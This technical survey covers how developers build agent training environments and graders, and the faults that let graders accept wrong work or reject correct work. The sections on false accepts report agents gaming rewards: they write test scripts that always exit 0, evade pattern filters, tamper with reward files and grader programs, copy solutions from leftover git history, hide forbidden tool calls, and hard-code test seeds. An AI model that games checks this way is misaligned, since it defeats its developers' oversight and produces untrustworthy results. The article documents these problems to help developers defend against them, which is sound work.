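        return (lunch.price + dinner.price < 350
                and worst >= 4.0 and ticket < 120)
    if hotel.price >= 500:
        return best >= 4.0 and ticket < 180
    if hotel.price >= 200:
        return best >= 3.2
    return True
```

The agent has to search many combinations to find a plan, but checking a plan takes only a few comparisons, and any plan that obeys the rules passes. DeepSeek looked for tasks that, like the subset-sum puzzle, are hard to solve but easy to check.

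Even this showcase task has gaps. The request gives one rule for hotels at 500 to 800 yuan and another for hotels at 200 to 500, so a hotel at exactly 500 falls under both. The code above applies the stricter rule, so an agent that applied the looser one could score 0 for a defensible plan. The request has no rule for hotels under 200 yuan.

The filter in the last step keeps many hard tasks. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing. With the 16 attempts that *Endless Terminals* allows, the chance would be 15%. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it easily lets through tasks whose graders accept wrong answers.

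DeepSeek then tested four models on 50 of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had written them, solved 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62% and 82%. If DeepSeek's model had the same 12% chance on every task, it would have solved about 40% within four attempts, so its successes must be concentrated in a minority of the tasks. Since GPT-5 solved 82%, at most about 18% of the sample can be impossible, which suggests that most of the tasks DeepSeek's model failed are hard but solvable.

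For search questions, DeepSeek filters in the opposite direction. One agent explores web pages and writes a question with its answer, and several others try to answer it. A checking agent keeps the question only if the stored answer is right and every attempt is wrong. This removes easy questions, but it also favours questions whose stored answer is wrong, because even correct attempts at those are marked wrong. The method therefore depends on the checking agent to catch wrong stored answers.

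### Pull requests and databases in K2-Horizon

The K2 Team used 38,000 coding environments for reinforcement learning, about 1.5 times as many as DeepSeek. The environments came from a collection of at least 21 million merged pull requests. Fixed rules removed those that changed only documentation or version numbers, an LLM judge scored the rest, and the team drew a sample balanced across 17 technical fields.

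A program splits each change by file into a fix, which becomes the reference solution, and the tests that came with it. A model writes the instruction, and a second pass deletes names that would reveal the fix and claims that the tests don't check. The tests come from the project's contributors, whereas in Scale-SWE an agent writes them. An agent still writes the script that runs the tests, and in early runs the script often ran no tests.

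GitHub records a base version for each pull request, but the K2 Team found that in about 15% of cases the contributor wrote the change against an older version. If an environment starts from the recorded version, the reference solution may not fit the code, so the team starts from the last version that the contributor's branch and the main code have in common.

*K2-Horizon* also describes tasks with no grader. A strong model attempted them, and the team used the 2.3 million records of its attempts as training text, reasoning that a model can learn habits such as exploring a repository and recovering from errors even from failed attempts. Since no test filters out the failures, the team controls difficulty with hints. The request for a small change is usually a few sentences long, while the request for a large one often includes a plan with testing hints or the names of the files to edit.

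Every container in these tasks held the repository in the folder `/workspace`, and the model learned to look there. In later tests with the repository elsewhere and no mention of its location, the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team then varied the folder. The same problem could occur in any generated environment, because a pipeline repeats any detail that its template doesn't vary.

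The database environments start from only the name of a domain, such as flight booking. A model writes the tables and tools. As in *AutoForge*, a path through a graph of the tools becomes the reference solution. From that path, the pipeline builds a starting database in which the path is possible, and adds similar records as distractors. A model writes the instruction and the grader together.

Fixed checks on the code guard against two faults from earlier examples. One compares the exact values in the grader with those in the instruction, which should catch a hidden requirement like the key `archived_successfully`. Another requires rows outside the task to stay unchanged, which would catch an agent that also cancels order 1043. The K2 Team does not give the number of worlds or tasks for this pipeline.

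### The science task factory

The K2 Team's task factory is a coding agent that follows a file of written instructions in a loop, without supervision. It searches research papers and Stack Exchange, a network of question sites, for problems with a definite answer. It rejects problems that call for a proof, an opinion or a prose answer. For each remaining problem, it computes the answer with a script before writing any test, then builds the container, the instruction, the grader and the reference solution. If the grader rejects the reference solution three times, the agent abandons the task.

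An open model then attempts the task four times, and the agent examines each failure. If the model misreads the same clause in all four attempts, the instruction is probably ambiguous. If it gives the same "wrong" answer all four times, the grader may be incorrect. The agent repairs such tasks once and measures their difficulty again. It also tests each grader on deliberately bad answers, all of which must score 0.

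The factory's strongest protection against shared mistakes is a rule that the reference solution and the grader may not share the code that derives the answer. An additional check substitutes the expected answer into the original problem, for example by inserting a value into an equation and comparing both sides. This works only for problems whose answers are easy to test this way, which is one reason to choose them.

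This produced 9,220 tasks, 5,517 from Stack Exchange and 3,703 from papers. The largest groups are chemistry, numerical analysis and biology. The team labels 65% of the tasks hard, 31% medium and 4% easy. When several agents worked on the same source, they tended to choose the same few problems. In materials science, most tasks came to focus on two standard quantities until the team gave each agent its own subfield.

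Another pipeline turns published research into tasks with a graded reward. An agent takes a paper with its code, finds an experiment that runs within ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and sets up a working but mediocre version. The agent in training has to improve a measured value. With the baseline value b, the target t and the agent's result m, the reward is

R = (m − b) / (t − b),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The formula works whether higher or lower values are better. If the baseline error is 0.20 and the target is 0.10, an agent that reaches 0.16 earns 0.4. Under GRPO, such a reward separates a small improvement from a large one, which a pass-or-fail test can't do. A result better than the target earns nothing extra.

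### Open, purchased and generated tasks in Beam

Reflection collected several million tasks for its model Beam and trained it on nearly one million of the hardest tasks that were sound. Open task collections helped early in development but needed heavy filtering once the model improved, and Reflection rejected them for terminal work. Tasks from vendors were good, difficult and expensive. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, a million tasks would cost between 200 million and 2 billion dollars. Reflection concluded that it needed its own pipelines to reach this scale.

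One of these pipelines removes a feature from working software. An agent reads a project's documentation and code, picks a substantial feature, deletes it along with its tests, and writes an instruction to build it. In the shop, the agent might delete the gift card feature. The hidden tests must meet the fail-to-pass condition, and the project's remaining tests must still pass after the deletion. The resulting jobs span many files and are larger than the repairs in *SWE-smith*.

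For terminal tasks, a judge selects web pages that could supply material. A model turns each page into a task description, and a coding agent builds the complete task, with up to ten rounds to pass automatic checks. Reflection varies how detailed the descriptions are. In the short version of one task, the agent must merge two branches of a code project, keep the changes from both, leave no uncommitted changes and make sure the tests pass. The detailed version adds, among other things, that the agent may not install packages and that the project's own tests must cover both sets of changes.

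As with Wu and colleagues' rewritten tasks, the grader has to match the wording of the task. An agent given only the short version couldn't know that it had to extend the tests.

Reflection's mathematics pipeline starts from a syllabus. A model designs a graduate course for each of 38 fields, divides it into 8 to 12 modules and lists the main concepts, several thousand in total. It then writes questions that combine chosen concepts, sometimes from different courses. Each question needs a numerical or closed-form answer that a program can check. The syllabus determines which topics the questions cover, but a model still produces the answers, so Reflection has independent solvers derive them again to check them.

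Office work has no such answers. An agent starts from a real document and writes a manager's request, supporting files, a reference deliverable and a rubric of weighted criteria. During training, an LLM judge with tools opens the submitted files, checks the figures and scores each criterion. The reward is 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Because the authoring agent and its reviewer use models from the same family, Reflection has a model from another family vote on every accepted task.

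### Code checks and scored items in MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi describes five ways its agents create coding tasks. The agents start from pull requests, requests by Xiaomi employees, detailed specifications or features of existing code, or they extend tasks into longer ones with several dependent changes. The employee requests are unusual among generated tasks because they record what people wanted from a coding agent in their daily work, though an agent still writes the tests for them.

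For office tasks, one agent plans the folders, the software, and the contents of the files and databases, using web search for realistic detail. Other agents write the files and fill the databases in parallel, and a reviewing agent looks for names, totals and dates that don't match. The software is a set of mocks, which are local programs that imitate business applications, including their error messages. Mocks keep all their data on the same machine, so the trainer can reset them and outside services can't interrupt an attempt.

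A list of yes-or-no items determines whether the attempt succeeded. Code checks anything with a definite value, such as an entry in a database or the format of a file, and a model scores the rest. If the task is to recommend a supplier, for instance, code could check the totals in the spreadsheet, and the model would judge whether the recommendation follows from them. This resembles *VerIF*'s split between hard and soft constraints, but the items here concern files and databases as well as text. Xiaomi looks for ambiguous items by comparing repeated judgments and judgments from different models.

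During training, the scoring model is an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6. This keeps scoring stable and under Xiaomi's control, but the scoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it scores.

The security tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. The agent has to construct an input that triggers a given bug. No judge is needed, because the grader compares the resulting crash with the original crash report and accepts the input if the type of memory error and the place in the code both match. The instruction comes from the same report, so it specifies exactly what the grader checks.

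Earlier graders for such tasks accepted an input only if it crashed the old program but not the repaired one, so they rejected a correct input if the repair was incomplete and the input still crashed the program. Xiaomi's rule avoids this, but it would presumably also accept an input that triggers a different bug of the same type in the same place.

### What the developers leave out

The developers say more about their methods than about their task counts. DeepSeek reports how many tasks passed its filter, but says only that "thousands" entered it. Reflection doesn't break down its million tasks by source, so readers can't tell what share were generated.

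None of the four accounts of task construction gives the share of accepted environments that are still faulty. A list of acceptance tests shows which faults a developer looked for, but not how many remained. To estimate that number, someone would have to check a random sample of accepted tasks by hand, as Chae and colleagues did for their website graders. Reflection used experts to measure how well its automatic checks for terminal tasks work, but it gives no result.

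It is also hard to tell how much the generated tasks contributed. Reflection and Xiaomi mix them with purchased and open tasks, so a gain in their main training runs could have come from any part of the mixture. DeepSeek comes closest to isolating the effect of generated tasks, because it trained one copy of its model only on the general-agent tasks it generated.

Reported costs are similarly incomplete. Xiaomi spent 2.6 million dollars on reinforcement learning for its larger model, including about 330,000 dollars (12.7%) on grading. The total covers the attempts, the grading and the updates, but not building the tasks.

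Outsiders can check little of the data. DeepSeek released its model without the generated environments. The K2 Team writes that it released every pipeline behind its data, but its list of repositories has none for the database worlds. The list does include the task factory, so others can produce similar science tasks, though auditing those would reveal little about errors in the K2 Team's original 9,220.

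Xiaomi's release is the most useful for an audit because it includes both the tasks and their graders. It has about 3,000 software tasks with tests, 2,000 web-development tasks with visual grading, 1,000 security tasks with fixed rules and 1,000 office tasks with rubrics. A builder could run the software graders on untouched code and on deliberately broken solutions to measure how often the graders give the wrong result.

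## Graders that accept wrong or missing work

False accepts are easy to overlook because a task can appear to work even when its grader accepts wrong work. Seven design errors cause most of the cases that developers describe. Checking the minimum condition, R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1, exposes few of these errors because it doesn't test the grader on wrong work.

| Design error | Does the minimum condition expose it? | Remedy |
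|---|---|---|
| Success is already true at the start | Only if it affects the whole grader | Measure the change from the starting state |
| A script reports success without running the tests | Only if it always reports success | Confirm that real tests ran and decided the result |
| A check looks for a file but does not read it | No | Compare the contents with expected values |
| An error counts as a pass | Often not | Return 0, or drop the attempt if the environment failed |
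| A few fixed cases stand in for a general rule | No | Use fresh inputs, or test the rule itself |
| Nothing checks a stated requirement | No | Write at least one check per requirement |
| The agent can reach the answer or the grading files | No | Remove leftover copies and grade elsewhere |

### Success that is already true at the start

Suppose that gift card 7 in the small shop starts with 55.00 instead of 10.00, and a model writes this grader for the cancellation of order 1042:

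```python
def grade(before, after):
    cancelled = after["orders"][1042]["status"] == "cancelled"
    refunded = after["gift_cards"][7]["balance"] >= 40
    return int(cancelled and refunded)
```

The balance check is true before the agent does anything. If it were the only check, running the grader once on the untouched database would return 1 and expose the mistake. The status check hides the mistake because the order is still pending at the start, so the grader returns 0 then and 1 after the reference solution. An agent that cancels the order without refunding the customer also earns 1. With the original balance of 10.00, a refund of only 30.00 would satisfy the balance check.

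The fix is to test whether the balance rose by exactly 40.00, which requires the starting state as well as the final one. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates whole personal computers with websites, services and files, and gives every check in its graders the starting state, the final state and the agent's answer.

Reflection runs each terminal task five times with a script that does nothing in place of the agent, and requires the task to return 0 every time. Repeating the run can reveal a check whose result varies, for example because a service is sometimes slow to start. But this tests the grader as a whole, so it would not find the faulty balance check. Running each check separately on the starting state would find it. Shen and colleagues do this and require every test to fail, though checks such as "no other order has changed" need an exception because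 they should pass both before and after the task.

Developers describe this precaution more often than they report actual cases of the problem. One possible case is the task in Agent World Model that asked for a routine that may already have existed.

### Scripts that report success without running the tests

A test script reports its result through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means success, but a script can return zero without running any tests.

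In the K2 Team's early runs, the agent that built coding environments often took advantage of this. *K2-Horizon* explains that a script that always exits with 0 takes much less work to write than one that runs a real test suite. Such a script would also accept the untouched code, so the fail-to-pass check should reject it. To get past that check, a script can look for the files that the reference patch adds, or search the code for lines from the patch, as in the shop's status check.

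The K2 Team first added text patterns that reject scripts of these kinds, as well as scripts that rely on git to see what has changed and scripts that discard the test command's exit code. The building agent got around the patterns with inline scripts and custom commands. The team then added an LLM judge that reads the grading script and its execution log. The judge checks that the script calls a recognised test runner, that the result comes from real assertions, and that the result differs between the old code and the fixed code.

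Reflection has a similar rule. According to *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*, grading commands must not "manufacture success, suppress failures, or substitute superficial checks for behavioral tests". LLM judges check each software task against this rule, and Reflection excludes tasks whose graders still break it.

Builders could also have the model write the tests but replace its grading script with a fixed program that is the same for every task. This program would run the test suite, read each test's result by name, and return 1 only if every required test passed. It would count a missing or skipped test as a failure. This approach requires a standard test runner, which most software tasks have but many terminal tasks lack.

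### Why pipelines collect weak graders

The pipeline accepts an environment if its grader returns 0 and 1 when it should, and otherwise sends the environment back to the agent that built it or discards it. To write a grader that runs the project's tests, the agent must install the project, find the relevant tests, run them and interpret the output, and any of these steps can fail. The K2 Team's pipeline gives the agent at most 16 turns. A script that only checks whether a new file exists skips these steps and passes the first time.

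Selection would favour weak graders even if models wrote them only by accident. In a hypothetical batch of 100 generated graders, 80 run real tests and 20 use a shortcut. Suppose 40% of the real graders pass the acceptance test, because old software is difficult to install, and 95% of the shortcut graders pass. The pipeline then keeps 32 real graders and 19 shortcut graders, so the share of shortcuts rises from 20% to 37%. The share will rise whenever shortcuts pass more often than real tests.

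Repairs also tend to make graders accept wrong work. The pipeline reports a failure if a grader rejects the reference solution, but it can't detect a grader that accepts wrong solutions because it has none to try. A model that keeps editing until the failure disappears can therefore remove a strict check without causing a new failure, as in DeepSeek's loop. The remedy is to give the pipeline wrong solutions to try, as the K2 Team does for its science tasks.

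### Files that exist but say nothing

Suppose the shop's instruction also asks the agent to save a receipt. A model might write the first of these two checks:

```python
def receipt_exists(folder):
    return (folder / "receipt_1042.json").exists()

def receipt_correct(folder):
    text = (folder / "receipt_1042.json").read_text()
    receipt = json.loads(text)
    return (receipt["order"] == 1042
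            and Decimal(str(receipt["refund"])) == Decimal("40.00"))
```

The first function accepts an empty file. It still meets the minimum condition, because the file is missing at the start and present after the reference solution runs. The K2 Team's building agent made the same mistake in scripts that checked only whether the patch files existed.

The second function reads the order number and the amount, so a receipt for 4.00 fails. For a longer document, the check should cover every value the instruction specifies. Counting lines or looking for a heading is only slightly better than checking that the file exists. The second function also requires the exact field names `order` and `refund`, so the instruction has to state them.

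### Errors that count as passes

The stricter receipt check stops with an error if the file is missing or isn't valid JSON. The grader has to decide what that error means:

```python
try:
    passed = receipt_correct(folder)
except Exception:
    passed = True
```

A model might write a receipt check that passes when it can't read the receipt, to avoid failing the agent for a fault in the grader. An agent that writes no receipt then passes the check, while one that writes a readable receipt with the wrong amount fails. If the grader also compares the database, the task still returns 0 at the start and 1 after the reference solution, so testing those two cases doesn't reveal the problem.

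Command-line graders can make the same mistake without any error handling:

```bash
pytest tests/test_orders.py     # existing behaviour
pytest tests/test_refunds.py    # the requested fix
```

A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so this one ignores the result of the order tests. An agent that fixes refunds but breaks orders still earns the reward. Adding `set -e` at the top makes the script stop and report failure as soon as a command fails.

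The usual remedy is to return 0 for any error. This is fair when the agent's work caused the error, as with a missing receipt, but unfair when a server crashed. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model on several kinds of task at once, treats the two cases differently. If the infrastructure fails, it records a reward of 0 but leaves the attempt out of both the group comparison and the update. Counting the attempt as an ordinary failure would make the others in the group look better than they were.

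LLM judges can also overlook errors. Zhang and colleagues based the reward for office tasks on grading code, the state of the environment and an LLM's judgement. One attempt received the full reward of 1.0 even though the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over its 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected calls. The researchers blame the lenient grading.

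They changed the grading to count only successful calls towards completion, so an action the agent claimed but didn't take earned nothing. They also deducted 0.1 per malformed call, but the problem returned, and it returned again after they shortened the attempts. Training became stable only when they kept these changes and also ended each attempt at its first malformed call, with a reward of 0. The per-call penalty was apparently too weak, perhaps because an attempt with a few bad calls could still score higher than most others in its group.

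### A few cases in place of a rule

Many instructions ask for general behavior, such as "write a function that calculates the refund for any order", but the grader can only test particular orders. If it always tests the same three, a function that stores the three correct refunds passes without calculating anything.

The K2 Team found this in its science tasks, where a lookup table with 25 entries could pass one type of grader. Choosing the test cases at random did not help when the generator always started from the same seed, because it then produced the same sequence of cases every time. A solution could recognise the sequence and return stored answers.

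The same thing happens in data that developers have already used for training. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took patches that had passed the tests for SWE-smith tasks and ran them and the reference fixes on the same inputs. One patch contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. In a third case, a registry loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have and still passed. Only language models judged which differences made a patch wrong. But for 55 of the 60 patches that the first review judged wrong, Rajan's system wrote a test that the reference fix passes and the patch fails, which is stronger evidence than the verdict alone.

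A program that only looks up stored answers is very unlikely to pass if the grader draws new inputs. If its table covers 25 of 1,000 equally likely inputs, the chance that five newly drawn inputs are all in the table is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. The grader also needs a way to judge answers to new inputs. It can run a reference program, as in fuzz equivalence, or check a property of the answer, as the subset-sum checker does.

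Generating new test inputs for each attempt can make the reward less consistent, however. Reflection wants a grader to give the same answer the same reward every time, but a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs will pass some random tests and fail others. A large, fixed set of hidden inputs avoids this problem, as long as no solution can read or reconstruct it. If the containers might leak files, generating several hundred new inputs per attempt seems safer, because correct programs will pass every time and most faulty ones will fail.

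The K2 Team now requires graders to test the rule stated in the instruction, and runs memorised outputs through each grader to confirm that it rejects them.

### Requirements that nothing checks

A grader's tests can all be correct and still miss part of the request. Rajan describes a rewarded patch to a server that issues access tokens, which removed the server's checks that requests were encrypted and signed by an approved method. In R2E-Gym, another set of training tasks from software projects, a rewarded patch sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, even though the relevant setting exists to prevent that.

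Ordinary tests often miss such faults because they check only that valid requests succeed. Testing a security rule means sending a request that breaks it and confirming that the program refuses. Likewise, if the shop's instruction asks for a tool that cancels only pending orders, the grader also has to try to cancel a shipped one.

Reflection requires a check for every constraint in the instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues build this into the reward by giving each task a list of N yes-or-no criteria and multiplying the results:

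V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

When a grader multiplies the scores for its criteria, one failed criterion makes the result 0. In one task, the agent has to save a ranked shortlist of surge protectors, put the best one in a shopping cart, write a restocking note and message a colleague. A separate script checks each step that changes something. Multiplying the scores doesn't catch a requirement that is missing from the criteria, so someone still has to compare the criteria with the instruction.

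Graders that add up points can check a requirement without enforcing it. In the office tasks in *Maco-RL*, any score of at least 0.70 earns the full reward of 1. If the message to the colleague is worth 0.2, an agent can skip it and still earn the full reward. A builder who wants partial scores can mark the essential items as mandatory and apply the threshold to the others.

Prohibitions are hard to check because the final result may look the same whether or not the agent obeyed. Some of the K2 Team's instructions forbade a particular tool, and agents used it anyway when the grader didn't check. When a grader searched for the tool's name, one agent hid the call inside a small program it wrote. Removing the tool from the container is more reliable than searching for its name.

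When the tool has to stay available, the grader can look for the effects of using it. Zhang and colleagues used Claw-Eval, a test of office agents that includes a vendor-evaluation task with the instruction to "only evaluate and analyze". An early version of their model wrote a good report and then submitted it to the finance system. The grader found the submission and gave the attempt 0.

### Answers and grading files within reach

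The last error involves where the grader runs and what the agent can see. Even a thorough test suite accepts a solution the agent copied from a leftover file.

A builder may overlook copies of the solution. A project's git history may contain the later commit with the fix, and installing the project creates further copies in build folders, package archives and caches. Tasks that ask for a missing feature are especially exposed, because the working feature existed when the builder set up the container. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang and colleagues trained on such feature tasks, called CodeWorld. In one early run, the agent retrieved code from such a copy in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

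They removed the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies of the projects and the duplicate source folders. They also restore the original test files before grading, so an agent's changes to them have no effect.

Reflection similarly rebuilds generated files from the reduced code in its own feature-removal tasks and scans each container for leftover copies of the deleted feature and its tests. Some of its generated terminal tasks had another kind of leak. They gave the agent a compiled program to treat as a black box, but the agent could open the file and work out how the program produced its answers.

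Developers disagree about how much commit history to delete. The K2 Team removes all of it. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon*, removes only commits later than the pull request behind the task. This lets the agent consult earlier changes, as a developer normally would. But it requires getting the dates right and finding every branch that contains the fix, so removing all history is safer when a pipeline handles thousands of projects without inspection.

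The grader also needs protection from the agent. In the K2 Team's early setup, the agent had full administrator rights in the container where the grader later ran. It could replace the Python program the grader used, write the reward file in advance, or leave a process running that changed the reward afterwards. Such tampering was the largest class of exploits the team found. The agent now runs without administrator rights, and before grading the system clears and locks the reward folder and stops any leftover processes. If one of these steps fails, the attempt gets no reward. The team reports that later audits found no more exploits of this class.

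Reflection goes further and runs the agent and the grader in separate containers. For software tasks, only the agent's patch is copied to the grader's container. This seems the better design where it is possible, because the builder doesn't have to anticipate each way of tampering. Separating them is harder when the result is a running service or a configured machine, because the grader has to inspect the environment where the agent worked.

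Agents can also find answers on the internet. The K2 Team's instructions for science tasks never name the source paper or web page, because an agent would look it up. Some of the systems that run the team's containers can't block network access, so the team treats its findings about leaked answers on those systems as provisional. The Qwen Team turns off the network for tasks that don't need it.

Removing leaked solutions from an environment seems to take away much of the benefit of searching for them, at least in the places the builder has cleaned. The Qwen Team examined attempts by one of its models after removing later commits and restricting the network. Attempts that searched the project's history succeeded 56.6% of the time, slightly less than the overall rate of 60.0%. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved the solution from elsewhere, but 72.3% of those succeeded. These are correlations,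 and agents may search more on harder tasks, which would make searching look less useful than it is. The team concludes that builders cannot anticipate every way an agent might find a solution, and it also monitors what agents do during training.

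## Graders that reject correct work

A false reject is harder to notice than a false accept because the task just looks difficult. Someone can catch a false accept by reading a successful attempt, but a grader that rejects all correct work leaves no successful attempts to read. Many pipelines also select tasks that models rarely solve, so they may keep the broken ones.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents rebuild engineering software such as circuit simulators. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders and test material. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

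Selecting tasks with low pass rates raises the proportion that have faulty graders. In a hypothetical batch of 100 tasks, ten have graders that reject all correct work. If a model also fails every attempt at nine of the 90 sound tasks, ten of the 19 tasks it never solves are broken. Dropping all 19 would discard the nine sound tasks too, and would keep tasks whose graders reject only some correct work.

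### Requirements missing from the instruction

The shop's cancellation tool might have an optional field for a note. If the model that wrote the reference solution filled in this field, it may require the same note in the grader:

```python
def grade(before, after):
    expected = copy.deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"][1042]["status"] = "cancelled"
    expected["orders"][1042]["note"] = "Refunded to gift card"
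    expected["gift_cards"][7]["balance"] += Decimal("40.00")
    return 1 if after == expected else 0
```

This grader returns 0 for the untouched database and 1 for the reference solution, so it meets the minimum condition. But the instruction only asks the agent to cancel order 1042 and refund it to the customer's gift card. An agent that does exactly this scores 0, and so does one that writes "Refund sent to gift card".

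If two of eight correct attempts write the expected note, training reinforces those two and discourages the other six, so the agent learns to add a note that nobody requested. The simplest fix is to leave the note out of the comparison. If the shop's policy requires a note, the agent needs to see that policy, and the grader should accept any reasonable wording.

The same fault occurs in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the tasks, and in 57% of those the grader didn't match the instruction. In a task about optimising a database query, for example, the grader required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction didn't mention.

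Graders for tasks built from merged code changes are prone to rejecting correct work because one change may fix several problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task's instruction covers only one, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

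Sometimes the grader contradicts the instruction, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a task that asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, while its grading script looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". The task had passed several rounds of human review.

Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to "solution fixation", in which people who know one solution assume its details are obvious. The agent that Shen and colleagues asked to review its own instructions seems to have had the same weakness. A reviewer who has seen only the instruction is more likely to find these oversights.

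### Comparisons that are too exact

A grader that compares the text of the shop's receipt with `{"order": 1042, "refund": 40.00}` would reject `{"refund": 40.0, "order": 1042}`, which has the same content. The K2 Team's graders for science tasks avoid this by parsing the JSON, comparing numbers as numbers and ignoring order where it doesn't matter. When one of these graders rejects a correct answer, the team first clarifies the instruction and then adjusts how the grader handles formats. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team never lowers the scientific standard.

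Even a task that specifies an order can have several right answers. The login task from the section on terminal environments requires the highest count first. If two users had the same count, either could come first, but a grader that compares the output with a stored text would accept only one order.

Numerical tolerances can also be too strict. Suppose a task asks for the area under sin x from 0 to π, calculated with the trapezoid rule and 100 steps, and the grader accepts answers within 0.000001 of 2. The exact area is 2, but this method gives about 1.99984. The grader therefore rejects an agent that follows the instruction, even though it accepts a reference solution that uses the exact formula.

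*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes how its team now solves every case with the method the instruction prescribes and records the error. The first time, the team found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet, and it deleted one case. Running the reference solution had not exposed these problems.

### One accepted method where several would work

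In software tasks, tests often depend on a name that the original developer chose, such as the name of the helper function in the pylint example. Another SWE-bench Verified task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly request.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on the Django task, the model recalled that version 4.1 had introduced `edit_only`. One successful attempt therefore doesn't prove that the instruction is sufficient, because the solver may remember the original code. Tests avoid the problem if they check behaviour through functions already named in the instruction.

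In data analysis, the choice of method can change the answer. Tu and colleagues examined tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. One task asks for a comparison of gene activity between a disease group and a control group, but the reference program also adjusts for sex. Another reference program removes two samples, though the instruction doesn't mention this. All five models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors noticed the removal, but an earlier expert review had not flagged it.

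A builder can specify the method in the instruction or accept the results of every defensible method. Specifying it is usually safer, since a range of accepted answers wide enough for several methods may also include wrong ones.

### Missing packages, time limits and crashes

An agent can also fail because its environment is broken. Among the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks, 43% had stopped working properly because something outside them had changed, such as a package version or a public web service. These changes also broke the reference solutions, so Buchanan and colleagues could detect them by rerunning those solutions. Generated environments that download packages during an attempt can break in the same way, and storing specific versions of those packages in the container prevents this.

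Another 29% had resource problems. The task writers had based the limits on their own usage, and some reference solutions reached the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need.

Time limits can also distort results on sound tasks. In the repaired benchmark, more than half of the failed attempts ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one scaffold than with another, but most of this gap disappeared when the researchers allowed 32 times as long, so it came mainly from speed. If speed isn't part of the task, a timeout is weak evidence that the agent couldn't do the work.

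The scaffold can cause failures too. In the software-rebuilding benchmark, the first runs of the model GLM-5.3 flash produced no code because the scaffold dropped any request that returned nothing for about six minutes. The model's longest turns took up to half an hour.

The previous section recommended returning 0 when the agent's work causes an error, but a fragile grader may crash on valid work. For example, the receipt check would crash if the agent wrote the refund as "$40.00", which is reasonable unless the instruction asks for a plain number. In the pylint example, the test file crashes while loading if the helper function is missing, so a correct patch fails every test in it.

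When many tasks share a grading program, its bugs can also affect many tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found that two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34 tasks they examined from other benchmarks. One bug ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. Builders should therefore test shared code more thoroughly than code for a single task.

### Concordant bugs

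The K2 Team calls a mistake shared by the reference solution and the grader a "concordant bug". The reference solution passes because both contain the same wrong derivation, and every agent that works out the correct answer fails. These bugs were the most common cause of tasks wrongly showing zero passes in four attempts.

Here is an invented example. A task gives a material's bulk modulus, a measure of how hard it is to compress, as 80 GPa. It asks for the compressibility, which is 1 divided by the modulus, in TPa⁻¹. One TPa is 1,000 GPa. The compressibility is 1/80 = 0.0125 per GPa, and therefore 12.5 per TPa, just as a price of 0.02 per gram is 20 per kilogram. The model that writes the task divides by 1,000 where it should multiply:

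```python
def reference_solution():
    return (1 / 80) / 1000        # should be * 1000

def grade(answer):
    expected = (1 / 80) / 1000    # the same mistake
    return int(math.isclose(answer, expected, rel_tol=0.01))
```

The grader gives these rewards:

| Submitted answer | Is it correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.0125 (not converted) | No | 0 |
| 0.0000125 (the reference) | No | 1 |
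| 12.5 | Yes | 0 |

The grader accepts the mistaken reference answer and rejects other wrong answers, so it passes both the minimum condition and tests with deliberately bad answers. But it harms training. If seven of eight attempts correctly answer 12.5 and one makes the same mistake as the reference, training strongly reinforces the mistaken attempt.

The K2 Team's substitution check catches the bug by putting the expected answer back into the original problem. The modulus, 80 GPa or 0.08 TPa, multiplied by the compressibility must equal 1. The correct answer gives 0.08 × 12.5 = 1, while the stored answer gives 0.000001. The team's rule against shared derivation code is weaker on its own, because a model can make the same mistake in two separate programs.

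The software-rebuilding benchmark had a similar error. Its reference program acted one cycle later than the worked example in the specification required. Tests didn't catch this because the expected results had come from the same program. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs, all one cycle earlier than the reference. They then worked out some expected results by hand and stored them with the task.

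### Reading the failed attempts

Failed attempts often show whether a low pass rate comes from the task's difficulty or from a fault:

| Pattern in the failed attempts | First thing to check |
|---|---|
| Every attempt gives the same "wrong" answer | The stored answer, derived another way |
| The values are right but a name or format differs | Whether the instruction specifies the name or format |
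| Every attempt misreads the same sentence | The wording of the instruction |
| Attempts stop at the time or step limit | The results with a higher limit |
| The error comes from the grader or a missing package | Whether the reference solution still runs |
| The attempts make different mistakes | Probably nothing, as the task may simply be hard |

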